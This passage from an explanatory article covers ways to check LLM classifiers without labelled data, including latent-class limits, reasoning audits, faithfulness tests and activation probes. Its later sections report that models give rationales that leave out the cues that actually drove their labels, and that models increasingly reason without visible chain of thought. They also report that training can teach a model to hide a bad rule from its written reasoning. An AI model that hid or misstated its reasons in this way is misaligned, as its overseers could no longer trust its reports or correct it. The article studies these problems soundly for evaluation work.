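| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 33.5 points |
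| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 2.7 points |

When the gap is small, correct and wrong answers receive nearly the same counts, so the model can barely separate them. In seven combinations the gap was negative, meaning that without the reference, the judges accepted wrong answers to the harder questions more often than correct ones. The method assumes a positive gap, so it ranked the answers in reverse order, and none of its intervals for the two error rates contained the true value. With unlimited data it would report a prevalence of 30% as 70%. The evaluator could not detect this from the ratings, because a good classifier with the opposite prevalence would produce the same counts.

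High correlation biases the estimates even when the gap is large. In simulations with a gap of 0.75 and ten ratings per item, the two error rates added up to 0.25. The repaired model underestimated this total by 0.10 when the correlation was 0.75 and by 0.19 when it was 0.90. These simulations used a simpler fitting method than the main study. With the standard prompt, six of the seven real models had correlations above 0.7 on the balanced set. As the correlation approaches 1, the ten ratings become copies of one label, and no statistical model can estimate the error rates from them.

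Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating the acceptance gap from a small labelled sample before relying on an estimate from unlabelled answers. Their correlation figures come from one kind of task and mostly small models, so other classifiers may do better or worse.

### What the answers alone cannot settle

The beta-binomial model replaces one assumption about shared errors with a weaker one. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) found that without any such assumption, when errors may depend on each other in any way, an evaluator can learn nothing about prevalence, because any value from 0 to 100% fits any set of answers.

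The proof takes one line. Let u be a pattern of answers, such as "yes" from two models and "no" from a third, and let p(u) be the share of all items with that pattern. Let q₁(u) be its share among truly positive items, q₀(u) its share among truly negative ones, and θ the prevalence. Then:

p(u) = θ × q₁(u) + (1 − θ) × q₀(u)

The evaluator sees only p(u). Suppose each pattern is equally common among positive and negative items, so that q₁(u) and q₀(u) both equal p(u). The right-hand side is then θ × p(u) + (1 − θ) × p(u), which equals p(u) for any value of θ.

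The answers may have nothing to do with the true labels. The models might agree almost perfectly because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature of the text. Adding more models, prompts or items would give a more precise description of the pattern of answers, but the new pattern could still be unrelated to the true labels.

Assuming that positive items are at least as likely as negative ones to receive positive answers doesn't narrow the range of possible prevalences, because the two could still be equally likely. Assuming that positive items are strictly more likely to receive them excludes only prevalences of 0 and 100%, because the difference can be arbitrarily small. The result also limits confidence intervals. A method that guarantees an interval containing the true prevalence at least 95% of the time, whatever the dependence between errors, must return the full range from 0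 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

Few evaluators doubt that a modern language model has some ability to recognise requests for medical advice, but their confidence comes from experience with known answers. The proof shows that unlabelled data can't justify that confidence. Dawid and Skene's method avoids the problem only by assuming independence, which rules out the possibility that a group of models agrees for reasons unrelated to the truth.

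### Limits from known error rates

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer use outside evidence about accuracy, which they call calibration, instead of assuming independence. Suppose we know from labelled items elsewhere that the classifier's sensitivity is at least 0.7 and its specificity at least 0.9. The classifier flagged 22% of the 1,000 messages in the running example.

The upper limit on prevalence comes from the medical messages that the classifier finds. It flags at least 70% of them, and these can't outnumber the 220 flagged messages, so there are at most 220 / 0.7 ≈ 314 medical messages. The lower limit comes from the false alarms. At most 10% of the non-medical messages are flagged in error, so the reported rate of 0.22 can be no more than θ + 0.1 × (1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the lower limit, and the two together are:

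(0.22 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≤ θ ≤ 0.22 / 0.7

The true prevalence is therefore between 13.3% and 31.4%, and both ends are possible. If 314 messages were medical, the classifier would have missed 30% of them and raised no false alarms. If 133 were medical, it would have found them all and wrongly flagged about 87 others. The actual number in the example, 200, lies between these two.

These limits hold regardless of how the errors are related, but they depend heavily on the minimum sensitivity and specificity. If the evaluator could guarantee only 0.6 for sensitivity and 0.8 for specificity, the range would widen to 2.5–36.7%. Rare categories need a particularly high minimum specificity. If the classifier flagged 5% of messages and the evaluator knew only that its specificity was at least 0.9, every flag could be a false alarm, so the lower limit would be zero.

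Adding more models may not narrow the range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied their method to labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 on 1,000 chatbot responses. Experts had judged 65% of the responses toxic. The labels from GPT-4, the most accurate model, bounded the prevalence between 49.7% and 70.7%. Neither the other models' labels nor a full analysis of how the three models' answers combined narrowed this range. Keeping only the number of "toxic" labels for each response, and not which models gave them, widened the range to 34.8–73.1%, nearly double. An evaluator who uses several models should therefore store each model's answer separately.

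Repeated runs become more useful once some calibration is available. One simulation used five ratings per item, a true prevalence of 65%, and an average accuracy known to be at least 0.7 on both positive and negative items. The overall share of positive ratings put the prevalence between 38.3% and 81.2%. Using the distribution of positive ratings per item narrowed this range to 47.9–78.4%.

The minimum values are uncertain because they come from a limited number of labelled items. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer replaced the measured sensitivities and specificities in the toxicity data with cautious lower estimates, the range widened from 49.7–70.7% to 46.8–74.4%. That is a modest increase, but the estimates relied on expert labels for all 1,000 responses.

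## Checking the stated reasons against the labels

The methods so far use only the classifier's labels. If the classifier also writes rationales, the evaluator can check those too, because a rationale contains claims that a reader can compare with the message. A reasoning audit is a check, by a person or another model, of whether a rationale is sound and supports its label. (Whether the stated reasons actually produced the label is a separate matter, called faithfulness.)

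### Four questions

An overall grade for a rationale doesn't show what is wrong with it. It is more useful to ask four separate questions:

1. Does the cited evidence appear in the item?
2. Are the premises true?
3. Does the label follow from the premises under the category definition?
4. Can a second reader, shown only the rationale with the label removed, tell which label it was written for?

Suppose the definition of medical advice covers only people's health. A user writes, "I've had a sore throat for nine days. Should I see a doctor?" The classifier labels the message medical and gives this rationale: "The user has had a sore throat 'for nine days' and asks whether to see a doctor. This is a request for help with a person's health." The rationale passes on all four questions. The quoted words are in the message, and the description of the message is accurate. The label follows because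 the definition covers requests for help with a person's health. A reader who saw only the rationale would also choose "medical".

Another user writes, "Bella has been limping since yesterday and won't touch her kibble. Can I give her ibuprofen?" The classifier again chooses "medical" and gives this rationale: "Bella 'has been limping since yesterday' and the user asks about ibuprofen. Bella is a child, so this is a request for help with a person's health." The quotation is accurate. The label would follow if Bella were a child, and a second reader would easily recover it from the rationale. Only the second question exposes the error, because the user mentions Bella's kibble, so she is almost certainly a dog.

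A different rationale for the same wrong label could fail a different question. If the classifier had written "Bella is a dog with a limp, and the user asks about ibuprofen, so this is a request for medical advice", its premises would be true, but the label would not follow from them.

| Question | Sore throat | "Bella is a child" | "Bella is a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence in the message? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
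| Are the premises true? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the label follow? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a reader recover the label? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first and fourth questions take the least work to answer, but they catch neither error. A text search can answer the first if the prompt requires exact quotations, and an auditor can answer the fourth without the message. The second requires the message and some general knowledge, such as what kibble is. The third requires the definition, and an auditor who misreads it as the classifier did will accept the rationale.

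Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose the rationale is only that the user asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for a limp. That is true, but it doesn't establish that the patient is a person. A strict auditor would fail the rationale on the third question, while a lenient one would fill in the missing fact and pass it. The instructions should specify which approach auditors take.

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach to explanations of why a text is toxic. It treats each explanation as an argument for a verdict and scores it on several criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses reasoning to rank whole models without an answer key. Each response must contain an answer, a step-by-step explanation and supporting evidence, and the method scores how consistent the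 reasoning is and how well the response follows instructions. It did better than majority voting and other rankings that need no labels. But the quality of such a ranking depends on the link between coherent reasoning and correct answers, which can be weak.

### Consistent rationales for wrong labels

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often models' rationales support their own verdicts, using a task with known answers. Five models judged whether short Python programs met a written requirement, without running them. Each requirement came with one correct program and one buggy one. GPT-4o then read each verdict with its rationale and marked the pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear. It was told not to judge whether the code was correct. This test is easier than the fourth question because GPT-4o sees the verdict.

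The models worked with three prompts. One asked only for a verdict, another for a verdict followed by an explanation, and the last for a corrected program as well if the verdict was "no". The results for GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, were:

| Prompt asks for | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | Contradictory or unclear rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 43 (26.2%) | 4 (2.4%) | None requested |
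| Verdict and explanation | 96 (58.5%) | 0 | 11 |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 120 (73.2%) | 0 | 17 |

In the explanation condition, 96 of GPT-4o's 328 verdicts (29%) were wrong, but only 11 of its rationales (about 3%) failed the consistency check. Even if all 11 belonged to wrong verdicts, the other 85 wrong rejections had rationales that supported them. In the fix condition, the same calculation gives at least 103 of 120. GPT-4o checked its own rationales, so another reader might have found more inconsistencies, but would have had to find many more to change the finding that most wrong rejections had supporting rationales.

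The contradictions that the check does find are still worth reading, because either the verdict or the explanation must be wrong. The type of contradiction also differed between models. Across all the tests, GPT-4o produced 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 147, and in 88% of them it accepted code that its explanation described as faulty.

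Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 rationales for wrongly rejected programs by the main reason given. In about 61%, that reason was a supposed mistake in the program's logic or in how it handled boundary values. Since the programs were correct, these are false premises, which the second question should catch. In another 26%, the reason was based on a misread requirement or one that wasn't there, which the third question should catch. Checking whether the rationale matches the verdict doesn't catch either kind of error.

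For code, an auditor can test a premise by running the program. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen compared how the original and fixed versions behaved on tests. In a new run, this cut GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose from 0 to 1.8%. Part of the gain is to be expected, because the tests included the benchmark's own, which are close to an answer key.

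Hate-speech classifiers show a similar gap between consistency and accuracy. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained two small models to label social media posts and explain the labels. GPT-4o-mini judged that at least 96% of the explanations supported the label and that, among those, at least 96% also fitted the category definition. One author independently marked 150 cases and agreed with GPT-4o-mini almost completely (kappa was 0.92 on whether the explanation supported the label). Yet the main versions of the two classifiers had macro-F1 scores of only 0.59–0.69. Macro-F1 is the average across categories of F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given a label that belong to the category) and recall (sensitivity).

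To get examples of bad explanations for training, Nghiem and colleagues gave the models wrong labels and asked for explanations that supported them. The models could write these, so an explanation that supports a label is little evidence that the label is correct.

### Flawed rationales for correct labels

The opposite mismatch is also common. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B predicted whether a language has a particular feature of grammar or sound, using data on related and neighbouring languages. Five people checked 180 of its rationales against the data in the prompt and found contradictions in 20.9% of them on average.

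The paper's accuracy figures imply that only 13 of the 180 labels were wrong. Even if all 13 had flawed rationales, about 25 of the 38 flawed rationales must have come with correct labels. The exact number is uncertain because the five readers agreed only moderately on which rationales contained a contradiction (a kappa of 0.42). They agreed much more closely on the labels (0.89), so in this task judging the reasons was harder than classifying.

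In the code study, when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program after a request for a fix, its explanation matched the recorded symptom 98.2% of the time but the recorded type of bug only 59.1% of the time. The second figure probably understates how accurate the explanations were. In one of the paper's examples, a loop should stop when a number reaches 0 but stops at 12 instead. The explanation identifies this fault but counts as a mismatch because it describes the fault as "missing logic", while the answer key lists it as a misused value.

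A failed audit therefore justifies rereading the item, but not automatically reversing its label. For Llama, reversing every label with a flawed rationale would have introduced more errors than it removed.

### Asking for reasons can change the labels

Adding a request for rationales to a prompt just to have something to audit is risky, because it can make the classifier's labels less accurate. On HumanEval, asking GPT-4o for an explanation raised its rejections of correct code from 26.2% to 58.5%, and asking for a fix as well raised them to 73.2%. GPT-4o also stopped accepting the few buggy programs it had accepted before, but this gain was small by comparison, so its acceptance gap fell from 0.71 to 0.41 and then to 0.27.

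The prompts asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o had not yet written an explanation that could lead it to reject. Asking for an explanation seems to have changed the verdict, perhaps by suggesting that there was a fault to find. The longest prompt may have strengthened that suggestion by asking for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was "no".

Other models gave different results on the same tasks. Asking for an explanation raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejections of correct code from 26.2% to 34.1% but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 25.6% to 23.2%. All five models rejected more correct programs when asked for a fix than when asked only for a verdict. These are older models and the task is code review, so the size of the effect may differ for a current model sorting messages. It is easy to measure by labelling the same items with and without the request and counting the labels that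 change.

If asking for rationales changes many labels, the evaluator learns little by auditing the rationales about the classifier that runs without them. The evaluator would then have to use the same prompt for the audit and the actual classification, or have a separate call explain labels the classifier has already assigned. The separate call doesn't change the labels, but its explanations may have even less to do with how the classifier chose them.

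### A second look at each explanation

An evaluator can ask whether the writer of a rationale still accepts it later, rather than whether it is sound. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used this test to separate human annotators' mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each choice, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

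A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepts their own explanation. In one pair of sentences, the first states that the price of newspaper inserts may be "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but rejected that explanation on a second look, since a low price doesn't rule out a higher one. Nobody else had chosen "contradiction", so the label counted as an error, even though two of the other annotators found the explanation acceptable. The two annotators who had chosen "neither" both still accepted their own explanations, so that label did not count as an error.

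The annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations. Removing the rest raised their agreement on labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Some disagreement remained, as intended, because some sentence pairs have more than one defensible label.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 or the other annotators could identify the withdrawn labels. GPT-4 read the annotators' explanations and estimated how likely each was to make sense, and the team ranked the 878 labels by their average score. Of the 100 most suspect labels, 46 were errors. When the team instead ranked the labels by how many times the other annotators had accepted their explanations, 47 of the 100 most suspect were errors.

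*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds. Four open-weight models wrote explanations for each possible label and then scored them from 0 to 1. A label is suspect if all its explanations score below a threshold. The table compares the methods on the 100 labels that each ranked as most suspect. Recall is the share of all withdrawn labels that are among those 100.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
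|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 11.4% |
| EVADE, best setting | 31.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4 judging human explanations | 46.0% | 35.9% |
| Other annotators judging human explanations | 47.0% | 36.7% |

The best version of EVADE was about twice as good as chance, but the annotators stood by more than two thirds of the labels it ranked as most suspect. The two smaller models mostly did little better than chance. One difficulty is that the models produced explanations for almost every label. The prompt allowed them to give none if a label had no reasonable defence, but three of the four averaged 3.00 explained labels per item, the maximum, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators.

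The models also gave high scores when they rated one explanation at a time, averaging between 0.71 and 0.85. Scores fell when the models saw competing explanations together, and the best result came from showing Llama 3.3 70B the explanations from all four models at once. An auditor should therefore see the arguments for the other labels as well as for the chosen one.

EVADE did better at cleaning training data. When Zuo and colleagues removed the labels it flagged and trained a small model called BERT on the rest, BERT's F1 rose from 0.58 to between 0.59 and 0.64, depending on the setting. Removing the labels that the annotators had withdrawn instead lowered F1 to 0.55. Neither kind of cleaning brought BERT's predictions closer to the spread of labels chosen by 100 crowdworkers, the other measure of success.

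An evaluator who uses EVADE without an answer key also has to choose a threshold. Zuo and colleagues chose theirs by comparing the results with human labels, and the best values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the model and setting.

Self-validation, like repeated runs, also misses errors that come from a consistently held mistaken belief. It works well for slips and hasty readings because it finds labels that the annotator or model no longer defends. But an annotator who believes that questions about sick dogs count as medical advice will probably still believe it a month later, and a model with the same belief will probably score its explanation highly.

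### What the wording gives away

The best evidence that rationales can signal errors comes from their wording. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of mathematics lessons. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled what teachers said with one of six "talk moves", such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning, and gave a short reason whenever they found one, producing 30,300 rationales. The researchers turned each rationale into weighted word counts and trained a simple program to predict from these whether the model's label matched the human experts' label.

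The best version, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), reached an F1 of 0.83, with a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.85 and an accuracy of 81%. These figures imply that about 54% of the cases belonged to the class being detected. A detector that put every case in that class would have an F1 of about 0.70, so 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. But the random forest's acceptance gap was about 0.61, compared with zero for that detector, so the wording did carry information.

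Rationales for wrong labels contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "realize". Rationales for correct labels were usually shorter and contained slightly more causal words, such as "because". The causal words were too rare to be much use on their own, at 0.18 per 100 words for correct labels and 0.12 for wrong ones. Counting hedging words can also mislead, because a hedge may not express doubt about the label. In the paper's example of a hedged rationale, the teacher clarifies that a measurement "might not be the whole volume", which is uncertainty about the measurement.

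Words specific to each category are easier to interpret. For the "restating" label, "verbatim" and "repeats" predicted a correct label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" predicted a wrong one. One rationale for a wrong "restating" label describes the teacher as "changing the words", which is not restating. The detector has learned a rough version of the third audit question. An auditor with the definition of restating could have caught the same error without training data.

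The detector had to be trained on rationales whose labels the team had already marked right or wrong. The test may also have been too easy. Ahtisham and colleagues put a random 80% of the rationales in the training set and the rest in the test set, balancing only the shares of right and wrong labels. The 30,300 rationales describe about 10,500 different utterances, or roughly three each. The paper doesn't mention keeping rationales about the same utterance together, so most utterances in the test set probably also appear in the training set, in a rationale from another model. The detector could then do well partly by recognising utterances that the models had mislabelled. A fairer test would hold out whole lessons.

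The pooled score also hides large differences between categories. Detectors trained on a single category reached an F1 of 0.86 for pressing for accuracy, but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to relate to one another's ideas. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were harder to detect than those by GPT-5 or o3. Because the models gave reasons only when they found a talk move, the detector can't find the moves they missed.

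*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) examines which words from a text a model mentions when it explains its label. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as companies and albums, and explained each label. Patil trained simple classifiers on labelled examples from the same datasets and used them to pick out the words in each text that counted most strongly for and against a label. The table shows the average share of these words that R1's explanations mentioned for news articles, with up to five words of each kind per article. R1 labelled 84.7% of the news articles correctly.

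| R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54% | 16% |
| Wrong | 41% | 29% |

The same pattern appeared in all three datasets and with both kinds of simple classifier that Patil tried. But the pattern is an average over many texts, and Patil did not test how well it identifies individual errors. For the news articles, even the explanations for wrong labels mentioned more supporting words than contradicting ones, so many of them would look normal.

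The pattern may also have a simpler explanation, that the contradicting words mostly reflect disagreement between the two classifiers. According to the paper, words count as supporting or contradicting the simple classifier's label, which may differ from R1's. If R1 calls an article business news and the simple classifier calls it sport, an explanation that defends R1's label will naturally mention words that count against "sport". An evaluator with enough labelled data to train the simple classifier could find those disagreements by comparing the labels, without reading any explanations.

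## Whether the stated reasons produced the label

A classifier can give good reasons for a label without having used them to choose it. A rationale is faithful if it describes what produced the label. Faithfulness differs from both correctness and plausibility, which is how convincing the rationale sounds. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model can faithfully report the reasoning behind a wrong answer, or give a convincing explanation that has little to do with what influenced its answer.

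In two of the earlier messages, one user asks whether to see a doctor about a sore throat and another asks whether Bella, a limping dog, can have ibuprofen. The classifier labels both messages medical, but the definition covers only people's health, so the second label is wrong.

| | Right label (sore throat) | Wrong label (Bella) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The rationale cites a request for help with a person's health, and the classifier did respond to that. | The rationale cites a request to treat a symptom, and the classifier does flag every such request. |
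| Unfaithful | The rationale cites a request for help with a person's health, but the classifier flags every message containing "doctor". | The rationale claims that Bella is a child, but the classifier flags every message that names a drug. |

A faithful rationale for a wrong label helps whoever maintains the prompt, because it reveals the bad rule. An unfaithful rationale could waste their time. For example, if the rationale mistakenly describes a pet as a child, but a drug name triggered the label, they might add a warning that pets are not children, and the classifier would go on flagging drug names.

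### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

The two rationales for the sore throat are identical, so a reasoning audit will pass both. That is the right result for this message. If the premises are true and the label follows from them under the definition, the label is correct however the classifier arrived at it. (If the definition is vague, there may be an equally good case for another label.)

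The audit doesn't show how the classifier will label the next message. If the classifier flags every message containing "doctor", it will also flag a question about who played the tenth Doctor in *Doctor Who*, and the auditor couldn't predict that from the sore-throat rationale.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating rationales as arguments for people to weigh, not as accounts of how the model decided. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim seems too strong for a single message where the reader can check the premises, but it is right when someone uses the stated reasons to predict labels on messages that nobody will read.

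A language model writes one word at a time, so a rationale that comes after the label can't have produced it. At best, the rationale correctly describes the grounds for the label. If the prompt asks for the reasoning first, the reasoning can affect the label, and the evaluator can test whether it does.

### Adding a cue that should not matter

The simplest test requires no answer key or access to the model's internals. The evaluator has the classifier label a set of messages twice, the second time with a cue that should make no difference, such as a note that a colleague thinks the message is medical. When a label changes to the suggested one, the evaluator checks whether the rationale mentions the note. If the note caused the change and the rationale omits it, the rationale is unfaithful.

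Some labels would have changed without the note. Suppose 60 of 1,000 labels change to "medical" when the evaluator adds the note, and 20 do when the evaluator reruns the original prompt. The note then accounts for about 40 of the 60 changes. If 10 of the rationales for those 60 labels mention the colleague, the disclosure rate is about 25% (10/40) rather than 17% (10/60).

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with prompts that either suggested an answer or arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always A. These cues lowered accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations supported the wrong answers while almost never mentioning the cue. Models trained to reason at length mention such cues more often, but not reliably. *Reasoning Models Don't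 Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) put hints in the questions and found that the rate at which models disclosed the hints they had used was often below 20%.

The test can prove that a rationale omits something, but not that it is complete. A classifier's rationales might always mention a colleague's note, which is conspicuous, and never mention that drug names affect its labels. An evaluator who suspects an influence like this can test for it directly, for instance by changing "ibuprofen" to "a biscuit" in the message about Bella and checking whether the label changes.

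Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons for caution with such edits. A missing comma can change a model's answer, so the evaluator should compare the effect of each edit with that of a trivial one. A model can also give a text the same sentiment label after the evaluator removes every word that expresses sentiment. This doesn't prove that a rationale crediting those words is unfaithful, because the model may have guessed the same label from the remaining text.

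### Removing or altering the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before the label, the evaluator can change the reasoning and see whether the label changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler. The answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks the larger models' answers depended on it less.

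In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied two such edits to yes-or-no classification. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement fitted a set of premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

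For each model and task, the team took 50 correct answers. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In another, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table averages the paper's results over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed when reasoning misleading |
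|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Sports plausibility | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. On anachronisms, they rarely needed the reasoning, but a misleading version changed about two thirds of their answers, so they evidently still took account of it when it was there.

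On logical deduction, the measured effect of the reasoning depended heavily on how the evaluator removed it. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% with reasoning and 72.4% without, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have depended on it. Yet none of its 50 answers changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning. The accuracy comparison also removed the reasoning from the worked examples in the prompt, but the ellipsis test kept it there, which may have helped the model to answer.

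### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer in the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. They recorded the activations at the final colon of each prompt, which ended with "Let's think step by step:". Using 500 training examples per task, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and took the difference as a direction. They scored 500 new examples by how closely the activations for each pointed in that direction.

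The score predicted the models' eventual answers very well on three of the tasks. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC was above 0.99 for anachronisms and social acceptability, 0.91 for sports and 0.75 for logical deduction. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67.2% of the anachronism questions, but the probe separated its "yes" and "no" answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.988), so it must have predicted most of the model's mistakes rather than just detecting the correct answer.

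A probe can predict a model's answer from activations that don't cause it. To test for a causal role, the team took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations while it wrote its response. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to the probe's. The control also changed some answers, since a model reduced to guessing between two options will change about half of them. But pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers for every model and task, and the difference was largest for the bigger models.

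The models gave written reasoning for their wrong answers, so the experiment also shows what models write to defend an answer imposed on them. In one case, a steered model accepted an implausible sentence about Lionel Messi on the grounds that Messi is a basketball player. In another, a model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

GPT-5-mini sorted these responses by two of the audit questions, whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed. The counts below come from a random sample of 200 that the team used to check how consistent GPT-5-mini's judgments were. The names in brackets are the paper's.

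| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 (sound reasoning) | 40 (non-entailment) |
| At least one false premise | 47 (confabulation) | 108 (hallucination) |

GPT-5-mini probably misclassified the five "sound" cases, since every answer in the sample was wrong. On a second pass, it gave the same classification 81.5% of the time. An auditor who asked only whether the conclusion followed would have passed 52 of the 200 responses, while one who asked both questions would have passed 5.

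Ordinary errors are probably harder to catch. GPT-5-mini was given the correct answer, which an auditor without an answer key does not have. Strong steering also damages a model's reasoning in general, and the share of responses that failed on both counts rose as the steering got stronger.

Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have influenced the choice of "yes" or "no" directly rather than through an earlier commitment. The results may also not hold for models trained to reason. On GPT-OSS 20B, the only such model they tested, the probe scored above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had hardly more effect than the control. They suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the text they write.

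### Newer models and training pressure

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a principled reason to expect written reasoning to matter on hard tasks. It argues that a model built on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, has to use its written text as working memory for any sufficiently long chain of steps. A shorter chain can take place entirely in the model's activations, and the maximum length of such a chain is changing.

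The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The best earlier model tested managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

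*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes for tasks that the model completes half the time. Fellows of the MATS research programme had estimated just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 by the same measure, and their median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

This changes little for sorting short messages. A person can label one in half a minute, so models could already do the task easily without writing anything down, and even the small models that Cox and colleagues tested usually didn't need their reasoning. The change matters more for items such as long court rulings, where an evaluator might have assumed that the model had to work through the case in writing. The trend will probably continue, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*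 (2026) found that as initial training makes models better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it out.

Training can also change what a model writes about its reasons. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can make it better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. If a team fine-tunes a classifier by rewarding rationales that pass an audit, the classifier might learn to stop writing "the user wants to treat a symptom" while still flagging every message about a symptom. The team would then lose the rationales that accurately explain wrong labels and so reveal a bad rule.

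### Reading the label from the activations

If rationales are unreliable, an evaluator might try to read the model's judgement directly from its activations. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give users of their commercial models. AISI also cautions that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

With some labelled examples, the evaluator can train a probe to predict errors. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing Before Saying* for two small models solving mathematics problems. Before a model had written a word, the probe predicted whether its reasoning would reach the right answer. The probe was 60–76.4% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. BERT, given only the text of the prompt, scored 53.5–69.1%. The probe beat BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 points in each comparison, so much of the signal seems to have been how hard the question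 looked.

Contrast-consistent search tries to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Applied to the chatbot messages, it would work as follows:

1. Write two versions of each item, one answering "yes" to the question "Does this message ask for medical advice?" and the other answering "no".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations. Subtract the average for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions, so that the difference between the two words does not dominate.
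3. Search for a direction in the activations that gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". The best direction is the one that makes the following quantity smallest, on average, over all items:

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

4. Label the item "yes" if the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ is above 0.5.

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement also makes this term zero, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. It is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. A direction with true and false swapped fits equally well, so the evaluator needs outside information to tell which end means true, as with the reversed solution in Dawid and Skene's method.

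Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly, which suggests that the activations can contain a better answer than the one the model gives.

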